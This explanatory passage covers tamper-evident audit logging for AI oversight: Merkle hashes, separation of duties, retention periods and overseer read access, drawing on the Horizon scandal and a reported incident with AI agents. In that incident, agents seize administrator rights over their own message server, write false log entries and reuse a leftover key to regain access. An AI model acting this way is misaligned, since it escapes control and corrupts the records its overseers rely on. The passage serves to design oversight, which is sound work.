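The auditor must check a chain one entry at a time, which is slow for a large log. A Merkle tree solves this by combining hashes in pairs until only one is left. Suppose the four original numbers are the entries' hashes, and the same toy rule combines them. Entries one and two combine to 185 (7 × 120 + 345), and entries three and four to 888 (7 × 210 + 418). These combine to 183 (7 × 185 + 888), the top hash, which the auditor keeps.

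The administrator can prove that the original entry two is in the log by showing the auditor that entry and two other numbers, 120 and 888. The auditor repeats the calculation and gets 183. With the altered entry, he would get 052. For a log of 1.2 million entries, about as many as the researchers received from the agents' message board, 21 hashes would be enough to check any entry. The auditor doesn't need to read the other entries, which helps when they are confidential. Web browsers already rely on public logs of this kind to check websites' security certificates.

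### What hashes cannot detect

A tamper-evident log detects changes to recorded entries, but it cannot show that everything was recorded. If a monitor never ran, the log has no entry for it. If the system wrote a false entry, as in 7% of the agents' transcripts, checking the hash will not reveal that it is false. The administrator can also change the newest entries undetected until the next hash is sent outside the company, so if hashes are sent hourly, up to an hour's entries are exposed.

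A hash can't restore lost data either. If OpenAI had sent an auditor hashes of the first message board, the auditor could have shown that a later copy was incomplete, but not what the missing messages contained. Only a second, readable copy of the log could show that. In 2001 Fujitsu discovered that tapes at both of its data centres had failed for the same six days of Horizon records. A courier then lost one of the tapes on the way to a repair attempt. Patterson reports that other archives reduced the gap to one day and that Fujitsu began reading tapes back after writing them.

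Some gaps are easier to find if the system numbers its entries consecutively and records a regular signal even when nothing happens. An overseer can also compare logs from different systems. Wijk and colleagues checked 100 randomly chosen messages from the board in their final dataset against the transcripts and found the exact action behind 93 of them.

### Separation of duties

Separation of duties means dividing work so that no one person or team can both do something and hide it. The engineers who run an AI system should be able to add entries to its log but not change or delete them. A different team should store the log, and both teams should have to agree before anyone deletes an entry before its retention period ends. The people who want a test to continue should not be the only ones who decide whether an alert is serious.

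Horizon had little of this separation. Fujitsu ran the system and held its records. According to Sewell's *Witness Statement*, Fujitsu's contract also required it to retrieve and analyse the data and supply witness statements. Dunks's *Second Witness Statement* describes a Fujitsu team that supplied audit data, and says he sometimes gave statements about the work he had done. The person who extracted the data is the natural witness to how he did it, but a court also needs somebody independent of Fujitsu to say whether the underlying system was reliable.

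AI developers also need to separate the log from their agents. OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights over the server that held their messages, so that server was a poor place to keep the only copy. OpenAI plans several independent layers of monitoring and clearer rules on who can pause a test, isolate a system or approve its return. These rules would improve oversight more if someone outside the team running the test had to approve the restart.

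A small hospital can't staff three separate teams. If its vendor won't copy each log entry to the hospital's own storage, the hospital could at least ask the vendor to send the latest hash to the hospital's auditor every hour. Sending hashes costs less than copying the entries and reveals nothing about patients, but the safety officer would still have to ask the vendor for the entries.

### How long to keep a log

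Fujitsu originally kept Horizon's audit data for 18 months and extended this to seven years in January 2004. When the Post Office asked for the records of Castleton's branch in October 2005, they were 19 to 22 months old, so the old policy would have allowed Fujitsu to delete them. By the time the inquiry asked in 2023, the seven years had also passed, and Patterson reports that the archive no longer held the branch's data. Fujitsu found a CD covering three weeks, but they did not include the day the inquiry had asked about.

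The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would just cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face, where OpenAI discovered the attack three months after the agents' first file, but not a dispute that takes years to reach court. Keeping every log forever would be expensive and put more private information at risk. A more practical rule is to delete routine entries on schedule but suspend deletion as soon as someone reports a possible incident. An overseer should be able to order the suspension herself, because the company may not yet accept that anything went wrong.

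### Letting overseers read the log directly

Direct read access means an overseer can search a copy of the log without asking anyone, but can't change it. The outside researchers at OpenAI didn't receive a nearly complete set of transcripts until 17 days after their first evening on site. With direct access, they could have looked for missing agents on the first day, although they would still have needed help to understand the data.

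The main security objection is that logs often contain passwords and keys, and each extra reader gives intruders another account to steal. The Hugging Face incident supports this concern. On 19 July, agents in a separate test found a server key that earlier agents had left in readable storage and used it to regain administrator rights. The company can reduce the risk by removing passwords and keys before storing log entries, keeping the overseer's copy on a separate system and recording everything she opens. Automatic removal will miss some secrets, so the most sensitive logs may have to stay on the company's premises.

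Privacy is a stronger reason to restrict access to customers' conversations and patients' records than to internal tests. OpenAI reports that the incident did not affect customer data, and it let the researchers read unredacted transcripts. An overseer could therefore start with full access to test logs. She could search customer logs with the names removed, and would have to record a reason before opening an entry that identifies someone. This would slow her down, but she wouldn't need the company's permission.

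Companies also want to protect trade secrets. OpenAI dealt with this by restricting what the researchers published. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. Readers lost some evidence, but the researchers could still examine the originals.

Employees may object that a complete record of approvals exposes them to blame. If they expect an overseer to read every message, they may move difficult conversations to the phone. A company can limit this by giving overseers access to formal decisions and the evidence behind them, but not to the whole staff chat. It could then require a logged approval before the system restarts a paused test, so that a decision made by phone has no effect until someone records it.
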